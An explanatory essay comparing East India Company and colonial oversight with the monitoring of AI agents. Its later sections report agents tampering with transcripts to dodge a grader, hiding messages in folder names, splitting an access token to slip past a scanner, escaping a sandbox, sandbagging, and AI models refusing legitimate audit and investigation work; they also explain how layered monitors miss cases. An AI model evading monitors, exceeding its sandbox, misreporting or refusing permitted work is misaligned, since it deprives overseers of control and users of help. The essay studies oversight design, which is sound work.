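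Hill tested whether the Office worked this way, using 2,581 records of governors' salaries from 1864 to 1910. Once the telegraph reached a colony, London could dismiss a governor sooner, so a smaller salary would have had the same effect. But salaries fell by an average of only £34, a statistically insignificant amount. Governors in colonies where more settlers died of disease also earned less, although the theory predicts they would need more to make up for shorter careers. Hill concludes that the Office did not rely on salaries.

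The telegraph result is weaker evidence against an efficiency wage than it looks. In the example above, eliminating the delay entirely would let London cut the extra pay from £500 to about £425, and Hill's estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of £75. The disease figures are harder to reconcile with an efficiency wage, though they may partly reflect that healthier colonies were richer and could pay more.

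Hill argues that the Office instead gave settlers power over their governors. Starting with Nova Scotia in 1848, it let colonies with many settlers elect governments that controlled domestic policy. Settlers could see what a governor was doing and respond in days. But this helps a distant principal only as long as the people given that power want what it wants. Settlers often wanted land that belonged to other people, who usually had little or no say in the elections.

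### Recall and the inquiry into Clive

Recall was the quickest of the heavier penalties, because London only had to send an order. In 1878 Sir Bartle Frere, governor of the Cape Colony, and the colonial official Sir Theophilus Shepstone reported that the Zulu king Cetshwayo was about to attack the neighbouring colony of Natal. According to Hill, they falsified the reports. The war that followed in 1879 cost the British government £4.9 million and killed thousands of people, most of them Zulu. London recalled both men.

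A recall stops a governor from doing more harm, but it does not make him bear the harm he has already done. Frere may also have hoped for a reward if the war went well. A governor in his position can gain a promotion or lose a post, while soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the losses, so gambling on a war can appeal to him even when it is bad for everyone else.

Parliament could threaten an agent's fortune as well as his career. After Clive's victory at Plassey in 1757, the new ruler of Bengal, Mir Jafar, gave him £234,000. A committee of the House of Commons began to investigate in 1772. In May 1773 the House found that Clive had received the money but refused to add that he had abused his power. It also resolved that he had rendered his country "great and meritorious services", and he kept the fortune.

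By then almost sixteen years had passed. If Clive could earn 5% a year, a court that took back the whole £234,000 in 1773 would have cost him only as much as losing about £107,000 in 1757. The court would have had to charge interest as well to leave him no better off. Clive also had a seat in the House that judged him, and the state had a stake in the revenues he had won.

### The trial of Warren Hastings

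Warren Hastings came home in 1785 after more than a decade at the head of the Company's government in Bengal. Two years later the Commons voted to impeach him, which meant prosecuting him before the House of Lords. The charges included his demands for money from the Raja of Benares and the seizure in the early 1780s of treasure from the Begums of Oudh, the mother and grandmother of that kingdom's ruler. The trial opened in February 1788. In April 1795 the 29 peers still taking part acquitted him on every charge.

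His defence cost about £70,000, and the proceedings took ten years of his life and most of his savings without ending in a conviction. The Company then covered part of his losses with a pension of £4,000 a year and a loan of £50,000. A later governor could learn from this that the Company would look after him even if he was guilty, which would hardly deter him. He could also learn that Parliament might ruin him even if he was innocent, in which case honest governors would be punished too.

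Richard Wellesley had sat in the Commons during Hastings's trial, yet within a year of becoming Governor-General he was at war with Mysore. He turned down £100,000 from the plunder of its capital, though he accepted a pension from the Company. The attacks on Clive and Hastings may have made personal enrichment look dangerous, but they did not make him cautious about conquest. In 1808 the Commons rejected a motion to condemn his treatment of Oudh.

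Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution of Hastings, argued in his opening speech that the Company's structure and culture encouraged its misconduct in India, as *Changing Place of Fraud* recounts. But only Hastings was on trial, so the Lords could not convict the Directors who had kept him in office or the shareholders who had taken their dividends.

### The Spanish residencia

When a royal official's term in Spanish America ended, a judge routinely held a *residencia*, an inquiry into his conduct in office. The judge questioned witnesses in secret and also invited complaints from the public, including Indigenous people. The official normally had to stay until the inquiry was over. The judge could fine him or ban him from office, and he had usually provided sureties before taking the job, so there was money to cover a fine. The Council of the Indies in Spain reviewed the most important cases.

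The residencia was better designed than impeachment in several respects. The official knew a review would come, the witnesses lived nearby, and he could not sail home first. In terms of the deterrence condition, it raised the chance of punishment and shortened the delay, but an official who broke the law in the first year of a five-year term still had four years to enjoy the proceeds.

The judge was often the official's successor, who might be harsh to make himself look good, or lenient because he would face a residencia of his own. Some officials bribed their judges or set money aside for the fines. An official who had shared his profits with the leading local families had fewer powerful enemies to testify against him. The most prominent men could also escape a final verdict. Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, became the subject of a residencia in 1526, but the first judge died within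 weeks, and the case was still undecided when Cortés died in 1547.

The review probably deterred open abuses with angry victims more than it deterred quiet arrangements that suited everyone with influence. It also came too late to stop anything an official could finish within his term.

### What can a model lose?

A Company servant who was dismissed lost years of income. An AI agent has no income, and a single run may last a few hours before ending permanently. The closest equivalent to a career is the future use of the underlying model, which a company may use for millions of later runs. But a threat to the model's future can restrain an agent only if the agent considers that future when it chooses what to do.

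Some AI agents respond to the prospect of a penalty, but not always as their overseers would like. The agents that altered their transcripts during the Hugging Face attack did so to make a penalty from the grader less likely, and they continued the attack. A threat of shutdown could lead a more capable model to do the same, or give it a reason to resist. The simulated experiments on replacement also raise the possibility of resistance.

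Most of what companies do to a misbehaving model works without any threat. In *retraining*, engineers change the model to make it less likely to repeat an act, whether or not it expected a penalty. The change reaches every later copy of the model. But retraining can change the wrong thing, so that the model learns to avoid only one particular trick, or to avoid it only where a grader can see.

Delay matters here too, because a model that performs 10,000 tasks a day will perform 70,000 with the old behaviour if a correction takes a week. OpenAI's research model had also trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI reports that after the repairs of early July 2026, agents running on the model soon found another way to communicate, by writing messages in folder names.

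*Withdrawal* means a company stops offering a model to users, perhaps only until it fixes a fault. *Shutdown* means it stops running the model altogether. On 25 July 2026, twelve days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model that had driven most of the attack.

Ending the model prevented new runs, much as recalling a governor prevents him from starting another war, but it was not a punishment of the agents. The loss fell on OpenAI, which had paid to train the model. That loss was limited because the model was a prototype the company had never intended to release, so no customers depended on it. Shutting down a popular product would cost far more, so a company might hesitate to do it.

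### Making the company pay

Threats that have little effect on software can still affect the people who run the company behind it, because a company has money, a reputation and a future to lose. Suppose better controls would cost an AI company $20 million and cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 10% to 2%. The controls would prevent $40 million of expected harm, so a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would buy them. But if the people it harmed could win their case only one time in four, the controls would save the company just $10 million, and taking the risk would be cheaper. A court could correct for this by awarding four times the damage in the cases that victims win.

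Under a *negligence* rule, a company pays for harm it caused only if it failed to take reasonable care, while *strict liability* makes it pay even if it was careful. Negligence seems fairer, but the victim has to show what the company knew and should have done, and the company holds most of the records. Strict liability avoids much of that dispute and still gives the company a reason to buy controls that prevent more harm than they cost. But it can discourage useful products that mostly benefit others rather than the company.

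Several companies may share responsibility. Before an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the user could have kept a key with narrower permissions on the machine, the model's developer might have trained it to be more careful, and Railway could have applied its 48-hour delay to every deletion. Economists usually recommend placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Here that was arguably Railway, which protected all its customers with one change to its interface and did so without a court order.

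California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, about four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Whether the harm was foreseeable depends partly on the warnings in May and June. A company that expects to be held responsible for ignoring such warnings has a reason to give its on-call staff the authority to stop a run, and to support them when an alarm turns out to be false.

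Liability can also make companies less open. Anyone suing OpenAI can quote the admissions in its report on the attack, so the next company might publish less. Courts and lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring incident reports.

The US Federal Trade Commission can investigate a company without waiting for a victim to sue. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. An inquiry can reach the managers who decide how a company tests and releases its models, though it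 is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

Even if the company is punished, a manager can escape much as the servant who sailed home did, by collecting a bonus for releasing a model early and moving to another job before the company is sued. Banks in Britain have to hold back part of their most senior staff's bonuses for several years, and can cancel the unpaid part if serious misconduct comes to light. AI companies could do the same with the bonuses of people who approve risky training runs and releases, much like the sureties of a Spanish official.

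Interest can compensate a victim for a late payment, but a late judgment does not help much with systems that change every few months. If California's case took as long as the trial of Hastings, it would end around the beginning of 2034, more than seven years after OpenAI stopped running the model. A court can order a company to change its practices during a case, but it first needs recent evidence that the danger is real and continuing, and the company controls the systems which that evidence must describe.

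## What did Parliament's redesign of East India Company oversight achieve?

Punishing governors after they came home did little to restrain their successors. Parliament also tried to change who could refuse, overrule or recall a governor while he was in office, mainly through six acts between 1773 and 1833. It could not make letters travel faster, but it could place critics in Calcutta, where they would hear of a measure before it took effect, or give more people in London a say in the reply.

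### 1773: a majority in Calcutta

In 1773 the Company needed a government loan, and Banglapedia's *Regulating Act, 1773* explains that Parliament passed a law as a condition of lending the money. The law was supposed to stop the Company's men in Bengal from abusing their power and to let ministers know what was happening there.

Keith (1922), in *Speeches and Documents on Indian Policy*, prints the main clauses. A Governor-General and four councillors would rule Bengal by majority vote. The Governor-General had one vote, plus a casting vote only if a death or absence left the council evenly divided, so in a full council he needed two allies to win a vote. Parliament named the first five men. For five years only the King could remove them, and only if the Directors asked.

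The Directors now had to copy each letter from India for the government within 14 days of its arrival. The Treasury received anything about revenue, and a Secretary of State received anything about civil or military affairs.

Parliament also provided for a Supreme Court in Calcutta, with four judges whom the King would appoint from among British barristers. The court could try British subjects in Bengal and anyone those subjects employed. The Governor-General and Council could make rules for the Calcutta settlement, but a rule had no force until the court agreed to register it. The King could still cancel a registered rule within two years after it was made.

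Two years was slightly longer than a review cycle by sailing ship, so Parliament had in effect given London enough time to reverse each rule. This suited regulations because London could repeal them, but it would not have worked for a war.

From August 1774, Parliament barred anyone serving the Crown or the Company in the East from accepting a present from an Indian. An offender forfeited twice its value, half to the Company and half to whoever informed on or prosecuted him, so an informer could earn the full value of the bribe. But a penalty of twice the bribe deters an official only if he has at least a 50% chance of being convicted.

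Distance had also made it hard to try people in England. Parliament admitted in the Act that earlier laws had failed because events in India were hard to prove in England. Judges in India could now question witnesses and send sealed records of their answers to England, where courts had to accept them as if the witnesses had testified in person.

Informing on Company officials was still dangerous. In March 1775 Nandakumar, a powerful Bengali official, accused Warren Hastings, the first Governor-General, of taking bribes. A rival then accused Nandakumar of an old forgery. The Supreme Court sentenced him to death, and he was hanged that August. Historians still argue about whether Hastings was involved in the prosecution. Either way, other Indians who knew of a bribe now had good reason to keep quiet.

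### The quarrel in the Council

Three of the four councillors, John Clavering, George Monson and Philip Francis, came out from England in 1774 and voted together against Hastings, the Governor-General. Only Richard Barwell, who was already in Bengal, supported him, so Hastings was unable to govern for two years.

In March 1776 Hastings described the result to Laurence Sulivan, a leading figure in the Company. He said the majority had repealed his measures or made them useless. The criminal courts hardly dared to act, and bandits were robbing people up to the edge of Calcutta. Bengal's tax settlement would expire in a year, but nobody was preparing a new one. Hastings wrote that even a decision in his opponents' favour would be better than leaving things as they were.

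Hastings was not a neutral witness, and his opponents had reasonable grounds for criticising him. They objected, for example, that he had hired out the Company's troops to the ruler of Oudh for a war against the Rohillas, a neighbouring people. Parliament might have wanted a council to question that kind of act. Keith thinks the council's majority put its energy into thwarting Hastings, but he also credits the quarrel with drawing Parliament's attention to India.

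A check on the spot can stop a bad measure before it does harm, but it can also stop a good one. Suppose a governor proposes 50 important measures a year, and 5 of them are bad. A fair-minded council blocks 4 of the bad ones and 9 of the 45 good ones. It is worth having if a bad measure does more than 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25, times as much harm as a good one does good. A council that dislikes the governor and blocks 40% of everything stops 2 bad measures and 18 good ones, so it is worth having only if that ratio is more than 9.

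The quarrel also brought back the delay that a local council was meant to avoid. The majority could outvote Hastings, but neither side could dismiss the other, so both wrote to London and waited. Monson died in September 1776, before London had settled the dispute. His death left the council split two against two, and Hastings took control with his casting vote.

In June 1777 news arrived that Hastings's agent in London had offered Hastings's resignation and that the Directors had accepted it. Hastings denied that he had resigned, and Clavering tried to take over the government. They put the question to the judges of the Supreme Court, who found for Hastings within days. A local authority that both sides would accept was far more useful here than a distant one. Parliament later required resignations to be in writing and signed by the man resigning.

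The judges' relations with the Council were otherwise poor. *Hastings's Administration*, a history of these years, blames Parliament for creating two independent powers without defining the limits of either. A landholder who denied the court's authority over him had to appear before it to prove his case, and some landholders went to prison first. Hastings defended this requirement because otherwise everyone would claim to be exempt. He also thought the court had saved people from being ruined by the Council. In 1781 Parliament exempted the Governor-General and Council from the court's jurisdiction for their official acts, which ended much of the conflict but removed a check on them.

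The rule that Bombay needed Calcutta's consent for a war shortened the delay but did not remove it. In the same letter of March 1776, Hastings discussed Bombay's war with the Marathas at length, then added a postscript saying that his remarks were now "of no consequence", because a letter from the Maratha capital, about a month old, had just brought news of a treaty. An exchange of letters across India therefore took about two months, while an exchange with London by sailing ship took eight to twelve months.

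### 1784 and 1786: a board in London and a stronger governor

By 1784 the faults of the first act were plain. Banglapedia's *Pitt's India Act, 1784* reports that the majority had obstructed Hastings and that corruption was as common as before. Ministers could also read the Company's letters but had no power to change its orders.

In 1783 Charles James Fox, then a minister, tried to hand the Company's affairs to seven commissioners. His opponents protested that he would also gain control of its valuable jobs. William Pitt, the next prime minister, left most appointments with the Directors. He set up the Board of Control, which had up to six members, all Privy Councillors (the King's formal advisers).

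The Board could see any of the Company's papers and alter any order about government, revenue or war. If the Directors did not produce a draft within 14 days of a request, the Board could write the order itself. It could also send secret orders about war and diplomacy through the Secret Committee, a group of at most three Directors who had to forward them without telling the others. The King and the Directors could each recall a governor.

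Philips found the Directors' comments on an early draft of the bill, which gave the Board power to "superintend, direct and control" the government of India. The Directors asked the ministers to remove "direct" because it would let the Board initiate measures, but the ministers refused. The Directors also wanted secret orders to pass through their own Court. The ministers agreed, then replaced the Court with the smaller committee in the final text. Philips calls it a "clever, dishonest bill" because it hid how much power the Directors were losing.

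A single man soon did most of the Board's work. In 1785 Henry Dundas chaired 49 of its 59 meetings.

Parliament cut the Council in India to the Governor-General and three others and let him keep his casting vote. He therefore needed only one ally to win a vote, as Hastings had after Monson's death. He could also postpone a councillor's proposal, but only for up to 48 hours and at most twice.

Bombay and Madras now had to obey Calcutta even if they doubted its authority, unless they held contrary orders from London that Calcutta had not seen. Orders could cross at sea, so Parliament took the simple and sensible step of requiring Calcutta to send with each order the dates of the latest instructions it had received from London. An official in Madras could then compare those dates with his own letters and see whether Calcutta was working from old instructions.

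In 1786 Parliament went further and let the Governor-General override his Council when he thought it necessary. Hastings had asked for this power without success, and Lord Cornwallis got it when he took the post. In thirteen years the number of allies a Governor-General needed on the Council had fallen from two to none. Councillors could still record their objections, but officials in London would read them only after he had acted.

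A company faces a similar choice when it has a second AI model approve an agent's actions. The second model's mistakes hold up the work if it can block everything, but if the agent can override it, its objections only leave a record for someone to read later. The company could set different rules for different actions, letting the agent override an objection to editing a draft but not an objection to deleting the only copy. The override of 1786, by contrast, covered decisions about war as well as more routine ones.

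### The charter acts of 1793, 1813 and 1833

The Company held its trading rights for fixed terms, so Parliament had to return to the subject every twenty years.

The *East India Company Act 1793* extended the Company's trade monopoly, which was about to run out, for twenty years from March 1794. The Board also got its first minister of its own, a President who answered to Parliament for India, although Dundas had already been running it. The Company paid the salaries of the Board that oversaw it. Parliament left the division of power between London and Calcutta much as it was.

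By 1813 British merchants outside the Company wanted to trade with India, and the Company was short of money. Parliament opened trade with India to these merchants but let the Company keep its monopoly of trade with China. It also required the Company to keep separate accounts for commerce and government, because it was hard to tell which was paying for the other. Lord Grenville, a former prime minister, proposed that the Crown rule India directly and choose officials by competition among candidates from the public schools. Parliament rejected this, partly because it did not want to reopen the question of who would control appointments.

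Parliament also gave the Board two months instead of 14 days to return the Directors' official drafts. That may have allowed more careful reading, but it did not speed up the reply.

In 1833 the problem was that the Company still both traded and governed, while its separate governments in India made their own laws. The British Parliament's *Government of India Act, 1833* ordered the Company to close its commercial business. The Governor-General of Bengal became Governor-General of India, and he and his Council could make laws for all the Company's territories. The Council gained a fourth ordinary member from outside the Company, who could sit and vote only when the Council was making laws. The government had to lay every new law before both Houses of Parliament, which could repeal it.

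The Directors objected that communications in India were still too slow for such a centralised government. Philips thinks they were right. Officials in Bombay and Madras had long complained of waiting for London, and now they had to wait for Calcutta more often. The Governor-General also had to keep running Bengal, although everyone agreed he had too much to do.

Few members of Parliament took an interest in the debates. Attendance rarely passed 150, and half the members present walked out when a Director presented the Company's petition.

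### Closer, separate, or more readers

The council and court of 1773 brought oversight closest to the governor, because they could stop some of his acts beforehand. Parliament then weakened the court with the exemption of 1781 and the council with the override of 1786. Calcutta's authority over Bombay and Madras also brought oversight closer, and that authority grew with each reform.

Parliament's separation of powers worked better in some areas than in others. The judges in Calcutta did not depend on the Council for their posts. After 1833 the people who governed British India no longer had the Company's goods to sell. Pitt had meant to keep the Board, which controlled policy, away from ordinary appointments, but the Directors began giving it a share of them as a courtesy, as large as the share each of their two chairmen received. This gave the Board an interest in the system it supervised.

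The copies for ministers in 1773 and for the two Houses in 1833 mainly added readers in London. The Board could also rewrite an order or send one of its own, but the months it spent on each draft made up about a fifth of the review cycle under sail. Its presidency changed hands seventeen times between 1784 and 1834, and according to Philips the presidents usually knew little about India. The Directors stayed much longer and supplied most of the knowledge.

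### The ban on conquest

In the Act of 1784 Parliament declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". The Act barred the Governor-General and Council from starting a war without express orders from the Directors or the Secret Committee, unless someone had attacked, or was preparing to attack, the British in India, a state that depended on them, or an ally they had promised by treaty to defend. If they went to war under this exception, they had to report to London as fast as they could, with their evidence and reasons.

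Francis, by then back in England as an MP, was unimpressed and warned that a Governor-General and Council who wanted a war could always "fabricate a case to suit their purpose". He had sat on the Council for six years and knew how little London could check.

The exception also widened with every treaty of defence, since each one added another state whose quarrels could justify a war. Parliament restricted such treaties, but London could authorise them or approve them afterwards. The rule applied to Calcutta but not to ministers, since the Board could order a war through the Secret Committee.

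The first governors under the new rule mostly tried to follow it. Cornwallis went to war with Tipu Sultan of Mysore after Tipu attacked one of the Company's allies. The rule allowed this, but the Company and its partners still took territory from Tipu in 1792. Cornwallis's successor, Sir John Shore, kept strictly to the policy of staying out of Indian politics, and in 1795 he stood aside while the Marathas defeated the Nizam of Hyderabad. Shore's obedience may have helped create the next emergency, because the Nizam came to rely on French officers and the next Governor-General, Richard Wellesley, treated French influence as a reason to act.

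Wellesley made full use of the exception. Tipu had asked the French for help, and about a hundred volunteers had arrived from Mauritius, then a French island. Wellesley could call this a preparation for war, though it was a small one. British troops killed Tipu in 1799. Over the next few years Wellesley took over the Carnatic and Tanjore in the south and much of Oudh in the north. He also restored the Peshwa, the nominal head of the Marathas, under British protection, and fought the Maratha leaders who resisted.

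London had little chance to stop the main campaigns. The fighting in Mysore in 1799 lasted about three months, and the 1803 war against two Maratha leaders lasted less than five. In each case, even a reply written on the day the news reached London would have arrived in Calcutta after the fighting was over.

But the wars are not a clean test of the ban on conquest, because some of the people in the home government who were supposed to enforce it wanted the conquests. Philips argues that Wellesley took his first ideas from Dundas and counted on the ministers' support. Lord Dartmouth, a later President, backed him whatever he did.

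The home authorities had more effect when they agreed on peace. In 1805 they sent Cornwallis back to India to end the expansion. Cornwallis soon died, but Sir George Barlow continued the policy, and the Secret Committee dictated the terms of his peace settlement with the Marathas in 1806 and 1807.

In 1816 the Pindaris, bands of armed raiders, attacked British territory. The Governor-General, Lord Hastings (no relation to Warren), went to war and by 1819 had destroyed the Peshwa's power and annexed part of another Maratha state. London's orders still shaped the treaties that followed, which tried to keep the Company out of the internal affairs of Indian states. A war with Burma in the 1820s added territory, and the British annexed Sindh in 1843 and the Punjab in 1849.

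Historians disagree about why the ban failed. Keith writes that "facts proved too strong to be resisted", which makes expansion sound almost unavoidable. Philips puts more weight on individuals and finds that only Wellesley and Lord Hastings ignored London's principles. In Philips's view, the Directors slowed expansion and so unintentionally gave the British time to organise the territory they had already taken.

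Philips also rejects the idea that the Directors opposed the wars to protect their dividend, since Parliament had fixed its rate. Conquest would even have given them more jobs to hand out. They appointed an average of 134 army cadets a year from 1793 to 1797, and 338 a year during Wellesley's wars.

Choi offers a different reading, which extends the historian Nicholas Dirks's argument that scandal helped to build the empire. Choi applies it to lesser officials, whose misconduct gave the British state a reason to take more control. On this reading, the reforms made the empire more respectable, whether or not they restrained it. That fits the growth of the Board's power, but it doesn't explain why Shore and Barlow held back and Wellesley did not.

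Philips's account seems the most convincing, because the 1805 policy change shows that events alone did not decide whether the Company expanded. But nobody can say how much land the Company would have taken without the ban.

### Bribes, jobs and accounts

Historians often give the reforms more credit for reducing corruption. Keith points to Cornwallis, who secured adequate salaries for the Company's servants. They no longer needed illegal income, and in Keith's view they became efficient and devoted to duty. This is plausible, since better pay made dismissal a heavier penalty. However, Indian taxpayers paid for the salaries, and Keith gives no count of offences before and after the change.

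Choi is more cautious about concluding that reform made the Company's officials honest. Investigations of fraud, embezzlement and false accounts continued until Company rule ended in 1858. Historians disagree about how well the Company enforced its rules, and the number of cases cannot settle the question, because a stricter employer can find more offences even if its servants commit fewer. Open bribery among senior officials probably declined, but the evidence for lower officials is much weaker.

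In London, some people sold appointments to Company posts in India. A parliamentary committee valued a post as a *writer*, a junior civil servant, at about £3,500. The Directors held secret inquiries in 1790 and 1799, and each time they found a fellow Director selling appointments and forced him to resign. In 1809 Parliament cleared the Directors of selling posts themselves, but found that people they had given appointments to had sold them.

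The Act of 1833 was meant to improve the choice of officials by having the Directors nominate at least four candidates for each vacancy, with an examination to decide among them. With about 40 vacancies a year, the Directors would have needed at least 160 candidates. They persuaded the Board to delay the plan, and in 1837 Parliament made it optional. The Board's President then promised not to use it, so the Directors, who in Philips's words had "cleverly and quietly cheated Parliament", kept control of appointments until 1853.

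Parliament redesigned the government of Bengal in 1784 without knowing whether the Company was solvent. When it debated Pitt's bill that year, London had received no complete and accurate accounts from India since 1781. A Commons committee still reported favourably on the Company's finances, but Francis told the House that the report was false.

Later committees had much more information to work with. India's debt grew by some £20 million while Wellesley was in office, and his friends claimed that the Directors had run it up to pay for the Company's trade. In 1811 a Commons committee found that money had, on balance, flowed from the trade to the governments in India. For the charter renewal of 1833, the Board hired a trained accountant, whose work led another committee to the same conclusion for 1814 to 1829, when the net flow was almost £5 million.

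These changes improved oversight, but the answers came years after the money was spent. Ministers also had to present an Indian budget to Parliament every year, which gave members a regular chance to ask about the cost of a war. Few members attended the debates, and after 1806 the budget was laid before the House each year without a debate.

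## Can the overseer be made as fast as the agent?

Parliament could change who read the letters from India, but only steamships and the telegraph made news arrive sooner. From 1870 London could usually reach the government of India by cable within a day, but southern Africa had no direct line until December 1879. In the autumn of 1878 the British cabinet could therefore reach its agent in India in hours and its agent in southern Africa only in weeks, yet both led it into wars it had tried to postpone.

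### Two wars in one winter

Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the Colonial Secretary, wanted Sir Bartle Frere to avoid a war with the Zulu kingdom. In November 1878 he wrote to the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph". He added that he didn't know whether he could control Frere even with one.

Urgent messages from the Cape went by steamer to an Atlantic island that had a cable. News of the Zulu victory at Isandlwana on 22 January 1879 took 20 days to reach London, so a message and its reply would have taken 40 days at that pace. Frere's officials had delivered an ultimatum to the Zulu on 11 December 1878, with 30 days to comply. Even if the cabinet had objected as soon as it heard, its reply would have reached Frere around 20 January, nine days after his army invaded. With a direct cable, the cabinet would have had almost the whole month to object before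 the invasion.

Lord Lytton, the Viceroy of India, already had such a cable. He wanted the ruler of Afghanistan, who had received a Russian mission, to accept a British one too. London told him to wait until Russia had answered a British protest. Lytton sent the mission anyway in September 1878, and Afghan officers turned it back at the Khyber Pass. Disraeli complained that viceroys who disobeyed orders ought to be "sure of success in their mutiny".

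The cable did give the cabinet some control. Lytton wanted to invade quickly, but in October ministers made him send an ultimatum first, which gained them a few weeks and a say in the terms. By then, however, Britain had suffered a public rebuff, and ministers were no longer willing to let the matter drop. The invasion began on 21 November.

Lytton's case suggests that Hicks Beach was right to doubt whether a telegraph would have restrained Frere. A cable can deliver an order in time, but the order restrains the agent only if he expects trouble for ignoring it. The telegraph probably helped more in other cases, since Anderson found that unauthorised conquests were much rarer in territories with a telegraph station.

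### What London did not know about Majuba

By the next war in southern Africa, London had its direct telegraph line. The Boers of the Transvaal, which Britain had annexed in 1877, rebelled in December 1880. In February 1881 the cabinet telegraphed Sir George Colley, governor of Natal and commander of the troops there, that he could offer the Boers talks if they stopped fighting, and that he should give them a reasonable time to reply.

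Colley gave the Boers 48 hours to reply to the offer. It could reach their leader, Paul Kruger, only by horse, and he was several days' ride away. Colley heard nothing in time and occupied Majuba Hill on the night of 26 February. The next day the Boers drove his men off it and killed him. Kruger's reply, which accepted talks, was dated 28 February.

A principal with a fast channel can give narrower orders because she can replace them quickly. Ministers in London could not judge how long a letter to Kruger would take, so they left the deadline to Colley, who wanted to fight. They could instead have ordered him to stay where he was until they telegraphed again, and for that they hardly needed to know the letter's travel time. Under sail, such an order might have stranded an army for a year, but by cable they could have changed it the next day.

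The cable was more useful after the defeat. Reinforcements were on their way and many officers wanted revenge, but the government chose to negotiate. The two sides signed a truce on 6 March, a week after the battle.

It also mattered who controlled the telegraph. In September 1898 a British army under Sir Herbert Kitchener met a small French expedition at Fashoda on the upper Nile. Kitchener had a telegraph line to Cairo behind him, while the French commander, Jean-Baptiste Marchand, had none. Paris first heard about Marchand from the British, who passed on Kitchener's report that he was short of ammunition and supplies. Marchand was in fact well supplied, but his government had to wait weeks for his own account and began the crisis relying on its opponent's. France had stronger reasons to withdraw than this false report, above all its weaker navy.

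### Software that watches software

People cannot read an agent's actions as fast as it takes them, and those who must approve too many soon stop reading. AI companies therefore use another model as a monitor, which scores how suspicious the agent's actions look, often using the agent's written reasoning as well. Other software lets actions with low scores proceed, sends those with higher scores to a person, and may pause the agent immediately if a score is very high. The monitor can block an action if it checks it before it takes effect, but the agent has to wait. Checking the log afterwards avoids this delay, but the monitor can then stop only later actions.

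OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automatic layers of monitoring. The first uses *activation probes*, small programs that look for warning patterns in the numbers inside a model as it runs. Next, a model reviews the activity, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

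Layers save money because the expensive ones check very few actions. Suppose each of the four layers passes on 5% of the harmless actions it checks and 95% of the harmful ones. Of a million harmless actions, the first layer passes on 50,000, the second 2,500, the third 125, and the fourth about six, which go to a person. But only 81% (0.95⁴) of the harmful actions reach that person, because each layer that reduces people's reading also misses some real cases.

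A monitor also has to read more than one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the model's command because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, each of which would have looked harmless on its own, and joined them again when the program ran.

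OpenAI stopped using this model internally and built a monitor that follows the whole run. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating seems too low for at least one case, in which the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out.

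Even a prompt response can come too late. The same model was told to post a result only on OpenAI's internal chat, but it found a way out of its sandbox and published the result on a public site. The company quickly closed the post, but other contestants in the same programming contest had already read it, and six later record entries cite it.

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026 and reported no serious circumvention since restoring limited access several weeks earlier. The same day, its security staff linked other agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The two reports are compatible because those agents were running in an evaluation without the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products.

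### Fast alarms and slow people

Software raised the first alarm about the intrusion at Hugging Face. A language model sorted the company's security alerts from the daily noise, and several signals together revealed the attack. Hugging Face then used AI agents to search the attack log for the credentials the intruder had touched and to separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first tried models on commercial services, but the services' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked requests full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in house. Hall and Thompson (2026) had similar trouble in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, when two of Anthropic's models refused to review transcripts of misbehaving agents. A company that plans to rely on an AI investigator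 should test before an emergency whether the model will accept the work.

After software flags a problem, the human response is often the slowest step. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that had found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, an agent could take about 50 actions before the review began and another 400 before the run ended.

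Some of that time may have gone on working out what the agent was doing, which is reasonable if stopping a run destroys days of work. But the split in the delay resembles that of the East India Company after steamships arrived, when letters travelled quickly but the offices still worked slowly. A better monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes, while letting a reviewer pause the run before investigating could have saved hours.

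### When the monitor is wrong

Hall and Thompson tested five models as auditors on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled. They allowed each auditor to flag 5% of the innocent transcripts by mistake. At that rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the cheating on tests and about 80% of *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do.

An auditor that catches most sandbagging can still leave a human reviewer with many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, and the auditor flags 8 of them along with about 500 that don't. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each flagged transcript needs about 85 hours to find the eight. A more sensitive auditor might catch the other two, but it would also flag more transcripts without sandbagging.

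Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are a poor way to catch nearly every case but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate works because one can subtract the expected false alarms:

share that misbehaved = (share flagged − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%)

If the auditor flags 8% of the transcripts, about 4% contain sandbagging, and nobody has to identify which ones. The method assumes that the auditor makes mistakes at the same rate on new transcripts as on the old ones. This assumption is uncertain because researchers usually produced the sandbagging examples by telling a model to sabotage its task.

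Adding a second auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two auditors that each miss 20% of cases will together miss 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they have the same blind spots.

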